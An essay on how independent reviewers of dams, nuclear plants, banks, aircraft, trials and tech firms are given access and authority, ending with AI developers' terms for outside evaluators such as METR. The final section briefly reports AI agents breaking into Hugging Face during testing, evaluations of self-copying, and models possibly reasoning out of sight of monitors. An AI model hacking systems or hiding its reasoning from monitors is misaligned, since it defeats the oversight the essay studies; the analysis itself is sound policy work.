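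Even a much better report may not change what the operator does. Honest audits in Gujarat reduced pollution at the factories most likely to face closure but had little effect on the others. If a dam board's report goes only to the Accountable Executive, the operator faces no comparable penalty for ignoring it, so choosing the board's members differently might produce franker reports without making the dam any safer.

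## Does placing reviewers inside the operator weaken them?

A reviewer who works on site every day can check what she is told, unlike a dam board on a two-day visit. An inspector living at Fundão in October 2012 would have seen the crews start work on the setback, and could have asked for the stability analysis every day until she received it. But she would also have worked alongside the mine's engineers for years, and might have come to see the dam as they did. At Oroville, the staff who most often saw the spillway got used to the water pouring from its drains.

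In DeAngelo's terms, working on site should make a reviewer more likely to discover a problem, but may make her less likely to report it. Over time it could also make her less likely to discover problems, if she stops noticing those that everyone around her considers normal.

American regulators have decades of experience with reviewers who work inside the organisations they review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) posts its own inspectors at nuclear plants. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, station examiners inside the largest banks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do some of its certification work.

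| | Nuclear resident inspectors | Examiners in large banks | Boeing's certification unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the reviewer | The NRC | The bank regulator | Boeing |
| What the reviewer can see | The whole plant, every day | The bank's managers and internal data systems | Design and production work, as a colleague |
| How long the posting lasts | Up to seven years at one plant | The OCC planned five years, but by 2018 its rule covered only managers | No set term |
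| Who can remove or reassign the reviewer | The NRC | The regulator | Boeing, though the FAA can take the work back |

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC began a trial of resident inspectors in 1974, according to its *Resident Inspector Program*. A plant's owner must give them a rent-free office if the NRC asks. Under the federal regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, the office must provide full access to the facility and enough privacy that nobody outside can see or hear what happens inside. An inspector can therefore phone her manager about a problem without the plant's staff overhearing.

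Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, so they may well meet its employees socially. The NRC (2022) discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant staff and makes them disclose any existing relationships. It also limits them to seven years at any one plant to guard against attachment to it. But the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, a chapter of its inspection manual revised in March 2025, doesn't limit how long someone can be a resident inspector or how many plants they can work at, so an inspector could still spend a whole career among nuclear operators.

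The manual defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism", so an inspector who bears a grudge against the plant isn't objective either. Managers must assess each inspector's objectivity in writing every year and, if they can, should watch her work on site at least once a year. They check, for example, whether she independently verifies what plant staff tell her. They also talk to the resident inspectors several times a week, which gives an inspector who works alone among the plant's staff regular contact with someone outside that group.

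Senior NRC managers must ask a plant's executives for feedback and tell them where to complain about inspectors. The managers must check that a complaint is valid before acting on it, but an inspector who asks awkward questions could still expect more complaints than one who doesn't.

Inspectors are not allowed to track or chart minor issues to look for trends. This rule presumably stops them from building a case out of trivia, but it also seems to lose part of the benefit of having them on site every day, which is that they are well placed to notice small faults becoming more common.

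Residents must also spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. That is very little time, but it may remind them that other plants do things differently. We can't tell from the rules alone whether a week elsewhere or a seven-year limit keeps inspectors objective. A handover period could make rotation less disruptive. In its June 2026 rules for residents at some sites other than power reactors, the NRC (2026) typically allows about three months for the departing inspector to hand over to the new one.

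### Examiners in the banks

The OCC has stationed examiners in banks since 1986, according to American Banker's *OCC Slow to Address Risks Posed by Large Banks*. The examiners have an outside employer, as nuclear inspectors do, but critics have long suspected them of regulatory capture, meaning that they serve the industry's interests at the public's expense.

The best-known evidence is a 2009 report that David Beim, a finance professor, wrote for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the financial crisis. According to passages quoted by PropertyCasualty360 (2014), a number of people believed that supervisors had deferred too much to banks and had therefore been less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim put the remark in a footnote. He says senior officers at the New York Fed asked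 him to remove it without offering an argument, and that he refused.

Beim collected this testimony after a disaster, when people were looking for explanations, and it doesn't show how often examiners found a problem and dropped it. But three weeks is too short for much of a friendship to develop. If the supervisor was right, examiners may have picked up the deference from colleagues who were already there, and moving each examiner every five years wouldn't have helped much. Beim also criticised the New York Fed's own culture as too risk-averse to respond quickly, a problem examiners could take with them wherever they worked.

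In 2013 a team of international regulators recommended that the OCC move its examiners out of the banks and into shared offices. The reasons in the OCC's published summary were mostly practical. Specialists were scarce, and from a shared office they could work on several banks and compare notes. The team also worried that examiners might "get stale" and become too familiar with a bank's middle managers.

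The OCC (2014) agreed to part of this. It planned to reduce the number of large-bank examiners on site and, in cities with more than one large bank, to move examiners to a different bank every five years. Examiners who stayed on site would keep unrestricted, real-time access to the bank's information systems. The OCC also planned to have 100 specialists looking across several banks, up from 21. This was a way to get a fresh view of a bank without losing the examiners who knew it well.

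In 2017 the OCC dropped its plan to move examiners out of the banks, which its head, the Comptroller, said wasn't practical. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the OCC's risk office hadn't formally analysed how this decision would affect the risk of capture. According to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), the rotation rule covered only managers, who made up 23.2% of the large-bank staff. The others belonged to a union whose agreement with the OCC didn't include rotation. The OCC still considered the risk of capture to be actively managed, which its risk office judged by whether staff complied with the rotation rule and how favourable the OCC's press coverage was.

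Examiners' time on site is changing again. In July 2026 the bank regulators said they would restrict how they send and store banks' most sensitive data, with on-site reviews as one alternative (Sanneh, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*, 2026). Two months later, Comptroller Jonathan Gould announced limits on how many days examiners can spend at a bank, as part of a push to narrow supervision (Sanneh, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*, 2026). Fewer days on site might make examiners less familiar with the bankers, but if they also can't take the data away, they will probably see less of it.

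### Do examiners on site learn more?

Banking has thousands of comparable ratings, which nuclear inspection and dam review mostly lack. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, analysed 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. They built a model to predict each rating from earlier ratings, financial figures and market data, and it explained 70–80% of the variation. They then looked at when examiners departed from the prediction, on the theory that an examiner who has learned something new will give a rating different from the predicted one.

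Examiners who visited the bank departed from the predicted rating by 0.027 of a grade more than those who worked off site, a difference equal to about 12% of the average departure. The difference was mostly at privately held banks, about which outsiders know least. Examiners based at least 50 miles away stayed 0.033 of a grade closer to the predicted rating than those based nearer. Beyhaghi and colleagues conclude that examiners who are physically present pick up information that isn't in the figures. They also cite Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), who found that oversight weakened and banks took more risk after regulators closed nearby offices.

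The effects are small, and an examiner's departure from the model doesn't necessarily reflect extra information. An examiner who had grown fond of the local bankers would also depart from it, by rating their banks generously. Unexpectedly generous ratings were followed by an increase in bad loans of 0.1 percentage points, on an average of 1.3%. If the generosity had mostly reflected good news that outsiders couldn't see, we would expect fewer bad loans. Some of the generosity was probably a mistake, or else the banks took advantage of it.

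The study compares visits with remote work, so it doesn't show how several years in the same bank affect an examiner. All four researchers also work for the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in showing that its examinations are worth the money. The results do suggest that location isn't the main influence on how strict examiners are. Some examiners were consistently stricter than others, whichever bank they examined. Average strictness also changed over time, from 0.28 of a grade below the prediction during the financial crisis to 0.08 above it in 2014. That change is more than ten times the difference between on-site and off-site work, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

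The examiner's employer also seems to matter. State and federal examiners take turns examining some American banks, and Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that the state examiners were more lenient. Because both agencies examine the same banks, differences between banks can't easily explain the gap. It probably comes from the agencies' incentives, training or habits. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) uses the rotation, and this difference in leniency, to study the effects of strict supervision in a crisis.

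### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

Congress has let the government delegate aircraft certification since the 1920s. Since 2009 Boeing has had an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which allows a unit of more than 1,000 of its employees to approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts for the FAA. Boeing pays them, but while they do this work, the law treats them as separate from the company and requires them to act independently of it.

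The case for delegation is mainly about expertise. According to the aviation blog View from the Wing, in *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers. The FAA could hardly repeat all of Boeing's work, and the people who designed a new wing probably know it best.

Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Critics in Congress said Boeing's managers had put undue pressure on employees who did approval work for the FAA, Fortune (2024) reported. In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Senator Maria Cantwell said in a statement for a 2024 hearing that the Act had strengthened the FAA's oversight and put it in charge of these employees. However, they remained on Boeing's payroll. In 2021 Boeing separated the administration of their unit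 from the design engineers and business divisions, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to whom they could take concerns.

The Act also ordered an expert review, whose panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), the panel's report, found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still punish a member of the unit through salary and furlough ranking, which affects who is furloughed first when work is short. Some members said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers had treated them differently or changed their assignments when they hadn't requested it.

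The new lines of authority existed only "on paper" for some engineers, who rarely dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. Boeing's audits of how well engineers performed their FAA work could involve the company supervisors who controlled their pay and careers. An engineer who refused to approve a design might therefore face a supervisor who wanted it approved and would later help judge the refusal. The panel asked for figures showing whether Boeing's changes had helped, but Boeing supplied none.

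Separation also made some engineers inside and outside the unit hesitant to discuss compliance with each other, because a heated conversation could look like interference. This is a loss, since easy conversation with the designers is one of the main reasons to have reviewers in the company.

Most of the evidence on retaliation is testimony. The panel describes what "some" members reported but doesn't say how many. The Act didn't direct the panel to investigate particular accidents. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The evidence on structure is firmer because the panel could read Boeing's procedures and see that they still described the old organisation.

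In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. It had earlier taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued these certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that over eight months the findings on production quality were "comparable" whoever issued the certificates, and it let Boeing resume issuing them for all aircraft of both types on 20 July 2026.

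Having the FAA and Boeing inspect aircraft in alternating weeks was a sensible test, and apparently better than what came before. According to View from the Wing, the transport department's inspector general found that a 2023 attempt to return the job to Boeing had no objective criteria and, for the 787, relied on only three inspections. But the FAA ran the 2025–26 comparison itself, so it was judging its own decision to delegate. Boeing's inspectors also knew during the test that the FAA would look at similar aircraft the following week, and they no longer have that reason to be careful. The test covered finished aircraft, so it provides little evidence about pressure on the engineers who approve new designs.

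### An outside employer and someone to report to

Of the protections in these three industries, having an outside employer is the best supported. A plant manager who dislikes an NRC inspector's findings can complain but can't cut her salary, whereas Boeing's managers had that kind of power over their staff even after a statute and a reorganisation meant to protect those staff. GAO points out that a bank can still tempt an examiner with a better-paid job, and suggests barring some staff from taking such jobs for a period after they leave the regulator.

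A legal right of entry protects a reviewer who might otherwise soften a finding to keep her access. A nuclear plant must have an NRC inspector on site however critical the last report was. The right also has to cover the documents a reviewer needs, because Fundão's board often lacked them.

The case for rotation is weaker and rests more on common sense than on measured results. In the factory audits, returning auditors reported slightly fewer violations, but they made short visits and didn't live on site. At a dam, it may be better to leave a good reviewer in place and regularly send in someone who works on other dams, as the OCC planned to do with its specialists.

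Reporting to someone outside the company helps only if that person is willing to act. The FAA's expert panel heard of cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's own oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting them. In such a case, an engineer could resist her employer with the support of the government staff who oversee her and still be overruled, and working in a government office wouldn't have changed that.

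Written records would at least make it harder to drop a finding unnoticed. GAO found that the OCC didn't require its examiners to document the internal debates behind major decisions about a bank, and required them to delete drafts of key documents. GAO recommended keeping the drafts, and it lists that recommendation as implemented after the OCC showed in October 2022 that it had tightened its documentation standards. If an examiner describes a weakness as serious in a draft and the final letter omits it, someone can now ask who removed it.

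## What can a review board do when the operator disagrees?

A written record can show that a reviewer objected, but it doesn't make the operator act on the objection. Suppose a dam board thinks a slope needs a buttress before the next raise, and the Accountable Executive thinks the buttress is a waste of money. What the board can do next depends on its authority, which has roughly five levels.

| The board's authority | What refusing costs the operator | What the board becomes responsible for |
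|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Very little, unless the refusal comes out after an accident | Sound advice; the decision is plainly the operator's |
| Comply or explain | The work of writing down reasons that someone may later quote against it | Recommendations specific enough to answer |
| Publication | Embarrassment, and perhaps nervous lenders or neighbours | Accuracy in public, and care with genuine secrets |
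| Escalation to a regulator | An inspection, and possibly an order or a fine | Judging which disagreements are serious enough to report |
| Power to stop work | Lost production until the board is satisfied | The cost of needless delays, and part of the blame if it lets unsafe work continue |

A board can have several of these powers at once. Most mining boards give private advice and may get reasons when the operator rejects it, while Montana's panel comes close to having the power in the last row over dam designs. The effect of a comply-or-explain rule depends heavily on who reads the explanation. An executive who has to justify a refusal to a legislature will probably think harder about it than one who only has to enter a brief reason in an action tracker.

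### A right to an answer, but no power to give orders

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees the sites where the United States makes and maintains nuclear weapons and handles the resulting waste. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns these sites, hires the contractors that run them and regulates their safety itself. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains that accidents at civilian reactors, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, led lawmakers to doubt that DOE could do all this without outside oversight. Congress created the board in 1988.

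The US Department of Energy (DOE) has no formal say in who sits on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates five respected experts in nuclear safety, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. About 110 staff support them, including resident inspectors at five of DOE's ten active sites. However, the president also appoints the Energy Secretary, who heads DOE.

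Under the U.S. Code, DOE must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information that the board considers necessary. This lets the board decide what it needs, a power the board at Fundão never had. It can also issue subpoenas, which courts can enforce, and set reporting requirements that bind the Secretary. The Secretary may refuse information only to a person who lacks a security clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties. Twice a year, the board and the Secretary must each tell Congress about any written requests the Secretary has refused.

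The board's main tool is a formal recommendation. U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out the procedure:

1. The board sends the Secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It publishes the final recommendation. The Secretary has 45 days, or up to 90 if the board agrees, to accept or reject it in public.
3. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board must reaffirm or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and send them to committees of Congress.
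4. If the Secretary accepts it, DOE has 90 days to produce a plan, with a possible 45-day extension, and a year to carry it out. If the work takes longer, the Secretary must tell Congress why.

The board can't issue orders. If a threat is imminent or severe, it also sends its recommendation to the president, who decides whether to accept it. Classified material stays secret throughout. The board reviews the designs of new facilities, but by law it may not delay their construction.

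A board may still be able to act after an operator rejects its recommendation. In 2019 DOE rejected the board's recommendation about the safety of plants at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. In 2023 the board used a separate power to require DOE to report every year on its efforts to protect nearby workers from a serious accident, such as a fire after an earthquake. DOE missed the report due in April 2026, and the board complained in a letter to the Secretary that month (DNFSB (2026)).

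### The dispute over Order 140.1

DOE first tried to narrow the board's access in May 2018 with Order 140.1, which replaced a manual whose first version DOE had developed with the board in 1996. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), DOE officials thought the manual was out of date and gave the board powers that Congress had not granted, such as accepting or rejecting DOE's plans for carrying out recommendations. They also thought it made the difference between DOE's role as the owner responsible for safety and the board's role as an outside adviser less clear.

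The order went well beyond correcting the manual. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020), it barred the board from covering DOE's employees and contractors in its safety recommendations, put some facilities off limits, and required staff to get direction from headquarters on what to tell the board. Much of the disagreement was about the meaning of "public". The law told the board to protect public health and safety, and DOE took this to exclude its own workers and any facility that it thought couldn't harm people off site. The board replied that it alone could decide what it needed to see, since finding out whether a facility was dangerous might require inspecting it.

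The Energy Secretary said that the order didn't hinder the board's work. The board could have issued subpoenas in response, but its chairman at the time, Bruce Hamilton, told lawmakers that such tools "slow down the process" (Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 15*). Going to court for each document isn't feasible for a reviewer who needs hundreds of them a year.

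In December 2019, Congress settled most of the dispute between the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Department of Energy (DOE) over the board's access. It added the health and safety of employees and contractors to the board's mission, changed "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access", and specified that access didn't depend on how hazardous DOE considered a facility. DOE revised its order on dealing with the board in June 2020. The Government Accountability Office found that the original order had been inconsistent even with the law before the 2019 changes. It recommended a written agreement on access, which DOE and the board signed in 2022.

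### An empty board

The board kept its legal powers but lost most of its members. Its chair retired in January 2025, leaving two members when the law requires three for a quorum (DNFSB Office of Inspector General, 2025). One of the two left in October when his term ended. Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, has been the only member since (Nuclear News, *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*, 2025). The 2019 law that strengthened the board's access also prevents members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms end.

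The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the board could not issue formal recommendations, which the Secretary has to answer publicly. That year ended in January 2026. Senior staff can still set reporting requirements because the departing acting chair delegated that power to them. But some DOE officials have cited the missing quorum as a reason for not responding, which the board says has no basis in law.

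In March 2026 two senior DOE officials sent field offices a memo about the board. They told staff to withhold draft safety standards and internal deliberations, and to refer to headquarters any request that might exceed the board's authority. They wrote that DOE, as owner and operator, must keep all decision-making authority, and that the board's staff had at times asked for more than the law allows.

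DOE has a point about facilities that have nothing to do with defence or nuclear material, because the board has no authority over them. Its position on drafts looks weak, because in 2019 Congress forbade the board to publish deliberative information that DOE gives it, which makes little sense unless the board may see such information. The officials also cited the rule that the board doesn't oversee the safety of the weapons themselves, but left out the next sentence of the law, which entitles the board to any information on weapons that it needs for its work.

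In its July report to Congress, DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit refusals in six months and called its problems with access the worst in its history. DOE had shut the board's staff out of a regular call about safety across the weapons sites, and out of planning meetings that they had observed for a decade. The board also couldn't complete a review of the electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosives from stray current at the Pantex plant in Texas. DOE had paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction, which in effect let the operator decide what the board could review.

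The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with the Department of Energy (DOE) on a process for checking documents for sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The access dispute was still unresolved in late November, when Neugeboren (2026) reported on it from Nevada in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns on nuclear weapons, blamed the White House in its *Virtual Briefing* (2026) for failing to nominate enough members.

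Most of this account comes from the board, and it doesn't prove that the plants have become more dangerous, but it shows a gap in an otherwise strong design. Congress stopped the operator from choosing or dismissing the reviewers, but didn't provide for a president who leaves their seats empty. A law could let members serve until their successors arrive, or let another body fill a seat after, say, six months.

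### Committees that see what the sponsor can't

A clinical trial's data monitoring committee has less formal power than the DNFSB but often has more influence. It is a small group of doctors and statisticians who examine the trial's results while it is still running. The sponsor, usually a drug company, appoints and pays the members. The committee can recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, but the sponsor makes the final decision.

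The committee's advantage is that it knows more than the sponsor. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor the sponsor's staff know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, but the committee can compare the two groups. If 30 patients have died, the sponsor may know only the total, while the committee can see that 22 of them were taking the drug. A dam board is at a disadvantage because it learns about the dam mainly from the people it is reviewing.

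A separate statistician prepares the comparison for the committee. In its 2006 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that this statistician be independent of the sponsor, because a company statistician who knew the interim results could let them influence decisions about the trial, even unintentionally. The committee typically meets the sponsor in an open session to discuss matters such as recruitment, then reviews the results in a closed session without the sponsor.

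The members also work under a charter, which they and the sponsor agree before anyone sees any results. It covers conflicts of interest, the timing of meetings and the evidence that would justify stopping the trial. Repeated looks at the data make false alarms more likely. If a drug does nothing and the committee tests it five times, each time with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Many charters therefore require much stronger evidence at an early look, such as a result that would occur less than once in a thousand trials of a useless drug. A sponsor that agreed to this threshold in advance can't easily dispute it after a bad result.

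A sponsor that overruled a committee's advice to stop a trial for safety reasons would have to defend itself to regulators, to the ethics committees that approved the trial, and to doctors who could stop enrolling patients. Good figures on how often sponsors comply are hard to find, but individual cases show how the protections work. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring committee had seen newer data, and told the company and US government agencies that the announcement might rest on outdated information. One of the agencies made the concern public within hours. AstraZeneca said the figure came from a planned interim analysis with a February cut-off, and two days later it published an updated figure of 76%. The committee could challenge the company because the committee had the trial data and could contact a government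 agency directly.

The secrecy of early trial results can also fail. In 2015 the drug company Orexigen disclosed early results from a trial of its weight-loss drug in a patent document. The results suggested that the drug cut serious heart problems by 41%. Once the trial had about twice as much data, the apparent reduction was only 12%, which could easily have been chance. The disclosure had compromised the trial, which ended early.

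Mine operators could copy the practice of agreeing on thresholds beforehand, though they can't be blinded to their own instruments because they need the readings to run the dam. If Samarco and its board had agreed in 2012 that construction at Fundão would stop whenever the strip of sand behind the crest fell below its design width, the board wouldn't have needed to persuade Samarco to stop in 2014.

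### Boards that technology companies created

Technology companies have voluntarily set up review boards, and most have found it easy to end or ignore them. In 2016 DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought, appointed a panel of independent reviewers for its health business. The business ran an app that alerted hospital staff to patients with kidney damage, and its use of patient records was controversial. The reviewers were unpaid, had a budget to commission their own investigations, and published critical annual reports. In the second, in 2018, they pressed DeepMind to clarify its relationship with Google's parent company. That November DeepMind announced that the app's team would move into Google, and the panel was disbanded. DeepMind's reason was that the panel had been designed for a British business and was unlikely to suit a global one. This may be true, but the panel ended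 just as its question about DeepMind's corporate ties became more important.

In March 2019, Google named eight outsiders to its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to advise on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google had chosen the members alone, so it had nobody else to help defend the choice. It dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before its first meeting, saying that it couldn't function as intended "in the current environment".

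Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, listened to its AI ethics board for several years. In 2019 it accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers for police use. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans for such drones in schools. Smith said that mass shootings demanded new ideas and that he wanted to start a public debate. Nine board members resigned. Axon paused the project at about the same time, so the threat of a public walkout may have led to the pause when the vote hadn't. But members can resign only once, and the board then loses the people most willing to object.

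Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has much better protection. The company put an initial $130 million into a trust that pays for the board, and the trustees can't remove members because of how they decide cases. Meta helped choose the first members, but the board has since played a large part in choosing new ones. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the board's wider policy recommendations, but it has to respond to them publicly.

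Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to remove a post, but Meta can reject its recommendations. In 2023, the board reviewed a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta obeyed the board's order to take the video down. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months, but Meta refused, saying this would be inconsistent with its policies. The board cannot compel Meta to answer its questions either. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, Meta declined to answer seven of its 46 questions, on grounds that included privacy, legal privilege and relevance.

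The trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board protects its members' pay and positions, but Meta still decides most of the important questions that go beyond a single post. A safety board with the same limits could order the repair of one crack but not a change in the construction method. The comparison is imperfect because these boards mostly dealt with ethics and speech, where a company can reasonably say that experts disagree about values as well as facts.

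### The argument over a veto

Giving a board the power to stop work would make its advice harder to ignore, but mining companies and DOE both object that it would weaken the operator's own sense of responsibility. An engineer who knows that a board must approve her design may check it less carefully, and a manager may treat approval as proof that the dam is safe. The board sees the dam for only a few days a year and can't replace the daily attention of the operator's staff. If the dam fails, the operator and the board can each blame the other. A board with a veto might also become timid, since its members would have to answer for every costly delay.

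An example with invented figures shows how much less careful the operator's engineers would have to become to cancel the benefit of a veto. Suppose the engineers miss 10% of serious problems, the board finds half of those, and the operator acts on half of what the board finds. Then 7.5% of serious problems remain. With a veto, the operator has to act on everything the board finds, and only 5% remain. The benefit would disappear if the engineers began to miss 15%, because 7.5% would again remain. An increase of half in missed problems seems like a large effect for a board that visits twice a year. But if the operator already acts on 90% of the board's findings, 5.5% remain without a veto, and even a slight loss of care would cancel the benefit.

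Withholding a veto also doesn't stop people from relying on the board. Samarco's board could only advise, but it still gave BHP the false reassurance that critics fear a veto would create.

Much of the objection is to a power of approval, which a board doesn't need in order to stop work. If every design needs the board's signature, the engineer can point to the signature afterwards. A board that may only halt work it considers dangerous does not certify a design by letting it proceed, so the Engineer of Record still has to justify the design. Some managers would treat the board's silence as approval anyway, but they would have less evidence to show a court.

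A stop order could also be temporary. The board might halt a raise for 30 days when it finds a serious danger or when the operator withholds a document it needs. Work could then resume unless a regulator extended the order. The operator would have a reason to answer quickly, and the board wouldn't have to run the mine. Under such a rule, Samarco's board could have held up work on the setback at Fundão until somebody had analysed its stability.

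## On what terms do AI developers admit outside reviewers, and what has come of it?

None of the terms Anthropic and OpenAI have announced would let an outside evaluator stop a training run or a release. Negotiations have been about what evaluators may see inside a developer and how much of it they may make public.

In early 2023, outside reviewers could see and disclose very little. A small nonprofit team called ARC Evals tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under confidentiality terms, to find out whether the models could do things like copy themselves to another computer and earn money to keep running. It never tested the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released. The team renamed itself METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) that December, according to METR's *Updates* page. METR later felt it had to explain that this work was not an audit, because some people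 believed it officially oversaw all the leading developers and would tell the public if it saw something really worrying. It thought developers' reluctance to share information was a bigger obstacle than its own capacity.

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of its models before release. By GPT-5, in 2025, these included tests of hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. They measured what a model could do but didn't examine what had gone wrong during training or how managers decided to release the model, which are questions closer to those a dam board asks.

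### The argument over editorial control

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack alarmed people well outside the field. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and wanted outside evaluators to be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would also admit evaluators and give them "employee-like access" to its internal systems.

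However, Reuters reported in October, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that in private negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

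The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Precautions under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Both could make the review worse, because employees may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and an evaluator who can work at only one developer has more to lose by offending it. METR has since reached agreements with both companies, so any ban on working at two developers can apply only to individual staff.

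Anthropic told Reuters that the report didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

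These replies conflict with the Reuters account less than they seem to, because a company can leave an evaluator's wording alone and still decide which facts are confidential. Reuters had seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. One of its sources said that information developers regard as crucial intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a company's method for training its latest model is a trade secret, but it could also explain why the model deceives people.

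More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story on CNA. Anthropic is also encouraging its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

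Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network) remain off limits. It is easy to defend excluding customer data and privileged information. Excluding architecture could matter for safety, because a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and safety monitors often rely on reading what the model writes.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. A day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the limitations of its work, according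 to a later version of the story on NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

METR has the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

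There is a reasonable argument for giving a new evaluator limited access at first, since Anthropic has to find out whether the evaluator can protect confidential information. But Anthropic will decide whether to promote the evaluator to a higher access tier after reading its review, so an evaluator that hopes to see more next year has a reason to be gentle this year. In the lowest tier, Anthropic could also block a harsh review. It would be better to base promotion on how well evaluators protected confidential information, as judged by someone who hadn't read their conclusions.

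Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent of the company, which excludes those who hold its shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. This is stricter than the mining industry's global standard, under which the operator pays its review board, but in both cases the company chooses its reviewers.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The daily working arrangements are quite similar, since METR's staff have desks at Anthropic but aren't employed by it. The legal position is different, because a bank has to admit its examiners, whose own record is mixed, and can't ask for different ones. Anthropic invited METR, under terms that Anthropic agreed to and could presumably end.

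### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. It chose four organisations, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes their terms at length. All four can publish something, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays.

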